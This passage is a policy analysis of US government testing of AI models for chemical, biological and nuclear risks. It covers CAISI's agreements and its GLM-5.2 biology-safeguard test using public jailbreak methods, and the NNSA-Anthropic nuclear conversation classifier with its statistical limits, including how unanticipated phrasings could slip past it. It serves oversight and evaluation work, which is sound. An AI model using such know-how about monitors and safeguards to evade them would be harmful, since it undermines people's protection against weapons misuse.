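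Callahan's office did not ask for new powers and relied on companies' voluntary commitments and existing laws such as export controls, though Callahan said that protection from prosecution might need regulation. This approach was reasonable in 2024, when the White House and the leading companies both wanted to cooperate, but it left nobody with a duty to carry out the recommendations.

### The National Academies study

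The order required the Department of Defense to hire the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private institutions that advise the US government, to study how AI could increase biosecurity risks and how it could reduce them. Their report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, came out in March 2025, almost two months after Trump revoked the order.

The Department of Defense sponsored the study, according to the official announcement, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025). The National Academies also credit the National Academy of Sciences, one of their own member bodies, and list an Army Research Office contract. The study's cost does not appear to be public.

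The National Academies committee's assignment was narrower than Biden's request. It covered AI tools trained on biological data, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, but not general chatbots. Its findings are therefore of little use in judging whether ChatGPT or Claude could help a novice, which most later government testing was meant to determine. The committee also had no access to classified information and did not try to assess threats from particular groups.

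The committee considered three harmful uses of the biological tools. It found that existing tools could design toxins, though the harm would probably stay local. They could give only limited help in making an existing pathogen more dangerous, because there was too little suitable data and the biology was too complex. No tool could design a completely new virus, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. In all three cases, someone would still have to make the toxin or pathogen in a laboratory. These findings describe the tools of 2024 and may not apply to current ones.

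The committee's method may stay useful for longer than its findings. The committee recommended that the Department of Defense and CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, adopt an "if-then" strategy. They would watch for new biological datasets, since a model usually needs good data to learn a new skill. If a certain kind of dataset appeared, they would test whether models had gained the corresponding ability, and if so, officials would look at how to reduce the risk.

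This takes fewer resources than testing everything continuously, and it doesn't restrict research based on guesses about the future. But it assumes that data come first and that someone in government is watching. It also partly conflicts with the homeland security review. Callahan's office wanted criteria for keeping some sensitive data out of public databases, while the committee wanted agencies to fund large public datasets that AI developers could use.

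The two positions are compatible if only a small, identifiable part of the data is dangerous. Otherwise, the homeland security approach is safer in the worst cases, because nobody can recall a dataset after thousands of people have downloaded it. However, it would hinder researchers who need the same data to develop vaccines and treatments.

### Who did what, and the joint task force

Under the order, the Department of Commerce handled guidelines, benchmarks and relations with AI companies. Its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models on 26 July 2024, the day of the deadline, according to NIST. The Department of Energy had the weapons scientists and secure buildings, and the Department of Defense paid for the outside study. The Department of Homeland Security assessed the overall threat and was also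 supposed to stress-test the screening of synthetic DNA orders once the White House had written the screening framework.

This division of work followed the departments' existing expertise, but testing a single model for CBRN risks could require several departments. Commerce could get access to a new model but have no one allowed to judge its answers about nuclear weapons.

President Biden issued a national security memorandum in October 2024 that directed CAISSI to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier AI models, including tests of whether they could speed up the development of biological weapons. It also directed CAISSI and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats. The Department of Energy was to start a pilot project to provide the staff and facilities.

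On 20 November 2024, CAISSI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders*, by the law firm Hunton, describes the taskforce as a way to carry out the memorandum. Its first members came from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health (Department of Energy, 2024). Ten national laboratories joined, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024). The taskforce was to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

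Trump had already won the election by then, so the task force had two months to establish itself before the change of government. It survived, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to an update from NIST. It does not appear to have published CBRN results under its own name, so outsiders cannot tell how much testing the agencies do together.

### After the revocation

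Trump signed a replacement three days after he revoked Biden's order. The text, reproduced by CustomsMobile, gave White House advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan and included a section on how to implement the revocation.

The companies' duty to report red-team results ended when Trump revoked Biden's order. The framework for screening synthetic DNA formally remained in place, but Trump ordered that it be revised by August 2025, and research institutions had to wait for the new version. CAISI continued its testing under agreements with the companies, and the nuclear agency continued its work on classified risks.

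*America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump's advisers published in July 2025, was closer to Biden's policy on CBRN testing than the revocation might suggest. It recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, with the developers and with agencies that had relevant expertise. It also recommended that agencies hire leading AI researchers and keep their tests up to date.

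Trump's advisers went further than Biden on synthetic DNA. Biden had suggested that suppliers could attest that they followed the screening framework. Trump's advisers wanted enforcement for institutions that receive federal research money, and a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. But the plan was a list of recommendations, without deadlines or a budget.

In June 2026 Trump signed another order on advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds some of the order's tasks similar to those in Biden's and describes the oversight of models as voluntary. The section on releasing frontier models in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the lead to the Treasury, to the Department of War (formerly Defense) through the National Security Agency, and to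 Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency. That choice suggests Trump's advisers were thinking mainly about cyber-attacks.

### Cuts to biosecurity staff

Testing policy stayed fairly stable, but the government lost many of the people who would act on the results. The Washington Post described the losses in an August 2026 story, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). At the end of Biden's term, about 30 people worked on a White House biosecurity team, according to three former officials. The team coordinated the agencies that deal with biological hazards and gave senior officials scientific advice. After Trump returned to office, the White House at times had nobody who worked only on biosecurity.

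The administration also closed the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy and the National Security Council's health security unit, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which draws on the same reporting. It broke up parts of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that dealt with biological threats.

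Much of this account comes from former officials, who may be inclined to think their old jobs were essential. But the White House did not answer the Post's questions about staffing. An official instead replied that Biden's policies had been limited and that the administration had worked on better ones for over a year.

### The partial revival

The pandemic office reopened in spring 2026, after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In August, Politico reported on a new initiative involving the White House cybersecurity office and a senior health official. At the Pentagon, a former health official who had led work to rapidly develop a COVID-19 vaccine was looking for ways to use AI against pandemics and biological warfare.

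OpenAI had meanwhile held several briefings on biological risks for the White House and about half a dozen agencies, and it provides the government with a version of its model designed for biodefence. Officials gain useful information this way, but a government with few biosecurity experts cannot easily question what a company says about its own product.

One former White House expert told the Post that officials had "kneecapped themselves" in making lasting policy. In September, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged Trump to restore the White House's capacity and update the national strategies on biological threats.

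On 5 November 2026 the administration filled one of the gaps the Post identified by publishing the new policy on synthetic DNA, more than a year late. Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research must now buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the order. NIST still has to write the standards. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI models.

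The administration's other new biosecurity policy, from July 2026, also has little effect on AI developers. It restricts laboratory work that would create or modify certain dangerous agents, including agents designed on a computer. It generally does not prohibit the computer work itself, unless an entity of concern, such as a hostile country, takes part.

The Washington Examiner reported that Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who could in principle combine test results with intelligence about attackers, much as MI5's new centre is meant to do in Britain. But the administration does not appear to have announced a CBRN role for the force, and the Congressional Research Service did not include it in its November overview of AI and biosecurity policy.

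### What an executive order can and cannot secure

The Department of Homeland Security delivered its review within about six months of Biden's order, and the Department of Commerce had draft guidance ready in nine. Congress would probably have taken longer to agree on a bill.

Work under the order also lasted if agencies had finished it or put it under contract. Trump could not undo a published report, and the National Academies completed their study because the Department of Defense had already hired them. A president who wants research to continue after the next election therefore has good reason to sign contracts early.

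The executive order could not secure follow-up work. Callahan's office said in 2024 that it would look for ways to carry out its recommendations through groups led by the White House, but the White House then lost most of its biosecurity staff. The if-then strategy needs people to watch for new datasets year after year, which a single study cannot provide. An executive order cannot create a budget for them, and Biden's instruction that the Department of Energy build testing tools applied only as far as "available appropriations" allowed.

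Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* cites the revoked order to argue that AI rules are brittle when they depend on a cooperative president. The compulsory reporting rule is a good example of this. The testing programme is a weaker one, since it outlived the order because the new administration and the companies both wanted it to continue, though it remains fragile because either side could change its mind.

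A law would help, but it would not be enough. Congress created the pandemic office by law in 2022, and the administration closed it anyway. Because of the law, the White House still had an office to reopen when Ebola spread. To keep experts in their jobs, Congress would also have to appropriate money for them each year and check that the administration spent it.

Senators have introduced bills that would do parts of this. One would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI and guard against its use for chemical, biological and radiological threats. Another would add engineered biology to the next national assessment of biological threats. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

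## The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre

CAISI is a small office in the Department of Commerce that continued after Biden's order was revoked. AI companies now work with it when they let the US government test a new model for chemical and biological risks, but it cannot force a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

The Biden administration called the centre the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which he called "pro-innovation, pro-science" in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The latest name probably follows from Trump's order that the executive branch write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which Open Magazine reported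 in *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. By 30 September NIST, which houses the centre, had retitled its AI topic page *Super intelligence*.

The centre's chemical and biological work began under Biden and continued under Trump. FedScoop's *NIST narrows in on risks related to chem-bio AI models* reports that the centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, asked the public about possible benchmarks and other ways to evaluate AI models built for chemistry and biology, and about ways to reduce the security risks. Trump's AI Action Plan later recommended that the centre lead the government's CBRN evaluations.

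### Agreements with AI companies

CAISI can test an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees. Anthropic and OpenAI signed research and testing agreements in August 2024. The centre has since renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

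The May agreements allow tests before and after a model's release, and developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. As in the British institute's tests, testers can better assess the model's knowledge of chemistry and biology with a version that refuses fewer requests.

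At least two companies supply such versions. When CAISI compared a Chinese model with American ones in July 2026, it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards, including filters outside the model, switched off. The developers' refusal training remained in place, so this kind of test could still underestimate what a model knows about a sensitive subject.

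Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the May agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. But within a week, the Commerce Department had removed the details from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's general site. That site did not include the terms of the testing arrangement, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*.

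The deletion does not prove that anyone cancelled the agreements. CAISI was still working with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in July, but those companies had signed their agreements in 2024. There seems to be no public evidence of what CAISI has tested under the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, or whether any of the testing concerned chemistry or biology.

### What CAISSI has published

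Since its joint tests with the British institute in 2024, CAISI seems to have published mainly on Chinese models. It needs no agreement with the developers to test these models, because they let anyone download them, and it runs them on its own cloud servers. It also has no American company's secrets to protect when it publishes the results, though it compares the Chinese models with American ones.

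| Model | Published | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | General ability, censorship |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | General ability |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | General ability, cyber-attacks, safeguards (including biology) |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | Cyber-attacks |

CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. It later put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI and the British institute studied Kimi K3 together and published the study as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

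Of these reports, CAISSI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has the most on CBRN, but only about one of its 21 pages covers biology. CAISSI tested whether the model would answer sensitive biological questions. It did not report any tests of dangerous biological ability, or anything on chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### The biology test of GLM-5.2

CAISI wrote a private set of sensitive biological questions and put them to GLM-5.2, other Chinese models and several American ones. It asked the questions plainly, then with publicly known methods of getting around safeguards. Language models graded the answers, measuring how many complied fully with the request and what share of that question's list of relevant keywords each answer contained.

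GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. Attempts to get around its safeguards often made its answers less detailed, so a red team that counted only whether the model answered might have called those attempts successful.

CAISI says the test measures compliance and detail, not accuracy. A model that confidently gives wrong instructions full of the right technical terms would look as dangerous as one that gives correct instructions. The result therefore shows how willing GLM-5.2 is to help, but judging the risk would also require a separate test of its biological ability. CAISI did not disclose how many questions the test had, though it did disclose that its similar cyber test had 30. The reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed includes that number.

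CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, including any extra filters for particular subjects, and the Chinese models without added filters, as someone who downloaded them would run them. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker could use, but it doesn't show that Z.ai trained its model less carefully than the American companies trained theirs, because much of the difference in results could come from the filters.

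CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on misuse because they cover only what people can get by rewording their requests. People who download a model can also remove its refusals.

### How far behind the open models are

If a determined user can remove the refusals, then what matters more is how capable the model is. CAISSI estimated GLM-5.2's general ability with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method gives every model an ability score θ and every task a difficulty score δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

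P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted the scores to results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks, then rescaled them so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model with even odds on a task would have odds of 10 to 1 (a 91% chance) if its score were 400 points higher, and about 3.2 to 1 (76%) if it were 200 points higher.

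On this scale, GLM-5.2 was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, in December 2025. That gap is within the four to eight months that the British institute cites for open models.

But a single score hides differences between subjects, and CAISSI did not include any benchmark of help with weapons. GLM-5.2 was far behind in software. On a test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 42%, against 61% to 80% for the three American models. In general science it was much closer:

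| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Olympiad science problems (FrontierScience) | 74.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% |

The scores for graduate-level questions are all so near the top that the test can hardly separate the models. On the olympiad problems, each score has a standard error of about three points. The standard error of the difference between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 is roughly

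√(3.1² + 2.9²) ≈ 4.2

points, so a gap of five points could easily be chance. The delay in scientific knowledge may therefore be shorter than six months. These are ordinary science questions, though, and do not test whether a model can plan or troubleshoot an experiment.

### Buying chemical and biological tests

In spring 2025, CAISI looked for outside firms to build chemical and biological tests for it. The public records of this purchase show in unusual detail how a government buys such work.

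NIST published the request on 2 April 2025 under the title *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*. The request still used the name AI Safety Institute and referred to the "significant present and future harms" of AI, although Trump had been in office for more than two months. Any firm could compete. NIST used simplified rules meant for commercial services and classed the work as scientific and technical consulting.

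Before it could make the purchase, NIST needed approvals under Trump's order setting up the Department of Government Efficiency's cost-cutting drive. It warned bidders that it did not yet have these approvals, that it could cancel the purchase if it did not get them, and that it would not repay anyone for the cost of preparing a bid. It issued four amendments in April and May, some of which changed the description of the work, and bidding closed on 17 June.

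On 14 August NIST chose five firms:

| Firm | Location given in the award |
|---|---|
| Battelle Memorial Institute | Columbus, Ohio |
| Deloitte Consulting | Arlington, Virginia |
| Frontier Design Group | Alexandria, Virginia |
| SecureBio | Cambridge, Massachusetts |
| Signature Science | Austin, Texas |

Battelle is a large research institute, Deloitte is a general consultancy, and SecureBio also works on the European Commission's CBRN contract. Signature Science also sells to AI developers. Such a firm knows how the models work, but it may hope for business from the companies whose models it helps the government assess.

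### What the firms were to deliver

NIST wanted firms to "provide or develop resources" for assessing the chemical and biological capabilities and risks of frontier models, so that the models could be tested before release. The work would be done "on an as needed basis", with no fixed number of tests. Signature Science understood it to cover specialised chemical and biological models as well as general chatbots. The company offered red-teaming and laboratory uplift studies, but CAISI may never order either.

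This vagueness is normal for a basic ordering agreement. An agency uses one when it expects to need a type of work but doesn't yet know how much, when or at what price, as Federal Compass explains in *AI ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES BOA*. When CAISI needs a new set of biology questions, for example, it can issue an order that describes the work and sets a price, but the agreement doesn't require it to buy anything.

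The arrangement suits a field in which a new model can make a benchmark too easy within months. But the first known order came on 17 October 2025, 198 days after NIST published the request. Most of that time went on choosing the firms, so CAISI should be able to place later orders faster. The firms, however, cannot easily hire a toxicologist or reserve a laboratory based on an agreement that may bring no work.

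### One ceiling of $3 million

The agreements have a ceiling of $3 million, but some records do not make clear whether the five firms share that sum or can each receive up to that amount. Five separate ceilings would total $15 million.

The five agreements almost certainly share one $3 million ceiling. NIST's award notice (2025) announces them together and gives a single "Total Agreement Ceiling Value" of $3,000,000. Signature Science also described CAISSI as issuing orders under "a $3M ceiling". Databases that record each agreement separately can make it look as if each firm has its own $3 million ceiling. A summary at the top of the award notice lists only Battelle beside the $3 million, and Federal Compass lists the same amount for SecureBio. Adding up the entries would count the same money several times.

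The agreements began on 18 August 2025 for one year, with four optional one-year extensions, so they could run until August 2030. If CAISI spent the full ceiling over five years, it would average $600,000 a year across all five firms. That could pay for specialists to write and check questions, but probably not for regular wet-lab trials with many novices.

CAISI had committed much less by late 2025. SecureBio had received one order, worth $331,800, or 11% of the ceiling. There appears to be no public record of orders to the other four firms, and no public description of what SecureBio was to build.

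The base period ended on 17 August 2026. NIST does not appear to have announced whether it extended the agreements, though it may have extended them without public notice. If it let them expire, CAISI would need another arrangement to buy new tests from these firms. The centre had only an acting director at the time, which could have delayed the decision.

### The budget and the House bill

For the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISSI, which is a limit and not a guaranteed amount. The money has to cover all the centre's work, including on cyber-attacks, and there seems to be no separate figure for chemistry and biology. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

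In June 2026 the House of Representatives' science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the centre a basis in law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored it. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2032, or $120 million in all, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

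Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" for the number of tasks the centre would have. He offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million a year, which would have brought the centre's budget above the British institute's, but withdrew it. He conceded that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISSI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. Obernolte withdrew another amendment, which would have removed a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

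That second amendment may matter as much as the money for CBRN work. CAISSI can buy questions from outside firms, but it needs its own chemists and biologists to decide what to order and judge whether the questions are good.

The full House had apparently not voted on the bill by early December 2026. Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a much broader AI framework that would include the legal basis for the centre. The framework is more controversial because it would also override many state AI laws. In August another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act, apparently the same framework. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Subramanyam also wanted new rules for containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging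 Face.

CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* that AI legislation had stalled by mid-September and that some House Democrats had asked the speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the coming recess until Congress passed safeguards. The House bill, like the senators' bills on AI and biosecurity, will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

No final fiscal 2027 appropriation for CAISSI appears to be public, although the fiscal year began on 1 October 2026. In November the Associated Press still put the centre's budget at $10 million a year.

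### Changes of director

CAISI lost two directors in the first seven months of 2026. In April the administration appointed Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, and removed him after four days. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote in a letter to Lutnick (Khanna, 2026) that many people attributed the removal to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Trump's officials had earlier labelled the company a supply chain risk, after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

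Chris Fall replaced Burns and was director when the centre announced the May agreements. Fall left in July after three months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, described the departure as a resignation. Khanna's letter describes Fall as resigning on the first page and as being pushed out by the White House on the second. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director while continuing to run NIST. The centre still had no permanent leader in early November.

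Testing can continue without a permanent director, as it did in July. But a temporary leader with another full-time job may find it harder to recruit weapons specialists or to resist more powerful agencies that want a say in the work.

### The halt in publication

Trump's executive order of 2 June gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, a larger role in AI testing. It told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. Under the order, companies could choose to give the government access to their models up to 30 days before a wider release. The order also let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

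A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISSI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The Journal's anonymous sources linked the decision to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. They expected CAISSI to keep testing models and sharing results within the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISSI was already doing.

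That complaint is stronger for cyber-attacks than for biology, because the order's classified process covers only cyber abilities. The order does not appear to transfer CAISI's chemical and biological testing to another agency. But the reported pause was not limited to cyber, so it could also keep biological results from the public.

Fear of biological misuse may justify withholding some findings, but it is a weaker reason to publish nothing. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI compared models' biology safeguards without printing the questions. An attacker would learn little from the report except that the Chinese models refuse less often.

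On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISSI publish "to the extent possible". In the letter, which his office released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Budd argued that open findings help researchers and benchmark developers, and that the centre's public warnings about weaknesses in Chinese models help businesses decide whether to use them. OpenAI, whose models CAISSI tests, had also called for a stronger centre.

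Despite the pause, CAISSI released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and the joint report on Kimi K3 came out the same month. Both models are Chinese. Officials may have allowed the reports because they support the administration's case for American AI, or because Chinese developers have no confidential agreement with CAISSI. The administration does not appear to have explained its rule for exceptions.

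Even the reports on Chinese models had become narrower. In the August letter to Lutnick, Khanna complained that the centre no longer published results on propaganda and censorship, although it was supposed to study them under the AI Action Plan. Khanna also asked why officials had blocked reports, why the page about the May agreements had disappeared, and what had happened to the two directors, but did not ask about biological or chemical testing. The letter requested answers by 1 September, but no reply seems to be public.

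In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Given the July releases, this probably means that the centre had published nothing substantial since July.

Without published results, outsiders have to judge CAISSI by indirect signs, some of which are not encouraging. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compares it with the British institute using system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's card for its 5.6 model and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISSI. The comparison is suggestive but limited, because companies choose what to include and CAISSI may have reported problems that they could not disclose. It also covers weaknesses in general, so it is little evidence of how good either body's biology tests are.

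### The White House reporting line

In the autumn, CAISI's place in the government became less clear. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there, and they did not identify the office in the published story. Officially, CAISI remained part of the Commerce Department.

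Some critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings on matters such as biological weapons to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI, but pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from a council of science advisers.

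The arrangement is informal, so no published rule specifies who may approve a biological test, see the results or stop a report. The companies that give CAISI access to their models may not know either. By early December 2026, the administration had not publicly clarified the arrangement and did not appear to have named a permanent director.

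## The US nuclear agency's work with Anthropic

CAISI has the agreements with AI companies, but most of the government's nuclear weapons experts work for the Department of Energy. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing in April 2024 whether Anthropic's Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the NNSA on a classifier that checks users' conversations for attempts to get such help.

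### Why a company cannot test nuclear risk alone

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment it exists. Restricted Data, the Act's term for this information, covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except for anything the government has declassified.

It is unclear how far the law applies to people who work out the information for themselves. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a writer had pieced together from public sources and interviews. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so the higher courts never decided the question. AI models also piece together public sources, so companies are unsure of the legal status of what their models write.

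The law makes ordinary testing difficult. A company's staff cannot write questions about secrets they don't know, and they cannot tell whether a detailed answer from the model is a correct design or a plausible mistake. An official cannot mark the answers for them, because confirming a correct one would reveal the secret. If a test produced accurate weapons information, the company might be holding classified material on ordinary computers.

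Because the agency's staff hold the classified information, Anthropic brought its model to them with help from Amazon, whose cloud business runs servers for classified government work.

### Testing Claude in a top secret environment

NNSA staff first red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, looking for ways people could misuse it to develop weapons. A pilot programme that ran until February 2025 extended the work to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a top secret environment before.

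The testing began six months before Biden called for classified tests in a national security memorandum. He had already directed the Department of Energy in a 2023 order to plan tools for testing AI systems for nuclear threats. In November 2024, Axios reported that it was unclear whether such partnerships would survive the change of president. This one continued under Trump for at least seven months.

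Anthropic planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations but did not publish them, so outsiders don't know whether Claude ever gave the testers dangerous information. The later decision to build a classifier doesn't show that it did, since a company might build one as a precaution. The models tested are also long out of date, so even the full 2024 results would be of little use in judging current ones.

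### How they built the classifier

After about a year of red-teaming, the agency drew up a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing nuclear weapons rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, so the company could learn what to look for without being told the secrets that made those signs worrying.

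Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier that can label conversations as they happen. To test it, they needed examples with known answers. The agency could not share classified examples, and Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations, so the company used sample prompts from the agency to generate artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked that the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

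This was a clever way around two kinds of secrecy, but it made the test easier than real use. The test prompts and the classifier were both based on the same experts' idea of a suspicious conversation, so neither would account for a user who approached the subject in a way those experts had not thought of. Anthropic also did not say whether it held back some prompts for a final test. If it adjusted the classifier using the same prompts it used to measure accuracy, the scores are probably too high.

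### The test results

A test of the classifier used more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were harmless, but the percentages reveal it. All the errors were harmful prompts that the classifier missed, and it missed 5.2% of those. If *h* is the harmful share of the test, then

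1 − 0.052*h* = 0.962

which makes *h* about 0.73. If the test had 300 prompts, about 219 were harmful and 81 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

Eighty-one harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless nuclear conversations would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 81 (0.964⁸¹ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic went too far when it wrote that the result suggested the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

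The detection rate is more certain because most of the prompts were harmful. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 98%, at least for prompts like those in the test.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even a low false alarm rate causes trouble when a classifier's target is very rare. Suppose a company monitors 10 million conversations and one in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a nuclear weapon. (Both numbers are invented, and the second is probably far too high.) The classifier would flag about 95 of the 100 harmful conversations.

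The other 9,999,900 conversations are harmless. If the classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand of them, it raises about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of the company's 10,095 flagged conversations are then harmful, although the classifier is right about 99.9% of the time.

In general, if *p* is the harmful share of all conversations, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the harmful share of the flagged conversations is

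*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With the same 10 million conversations, the result depends almost entirely on *f*:

| False alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful share of flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 49% |

For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate has to be about as low as the share of harmful conversations. To show a false alarm rate below 0.001%, a company would have to run about 300,000 harmless conversations through the classifier with no false alarms.

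The table somewhat understates the classifier's usefulness, because most conversations have nothing to do with nuclear physics and are easy to dismiss. If only one conversation in a thousand touched on nuclear subjects, and the classifier never flagged the rest, a false alarm rate of 3.6% on those 10,000 nuclear conversations would produce about 360 false alarms alongside the 95 real ones. About a fifth of the alarms would be real, and a small team could handle the total.

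The harm from false alarms also depends on how the company responds to them. If it blocks flagged conversations automatically, a student or engineer goes without an answer after every false alarm, whereas if it sends them for a second check, the only loss is the time the check takes. A second check that removed 99% of the 10,000 false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones would leave 100 false alarms and about 90 real ones.

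### What happened in real use

Anthropic used the classifier on an undisclosed percentage of Claude's traffic. It reported that the classifier performed well, though real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than the artificial ones.

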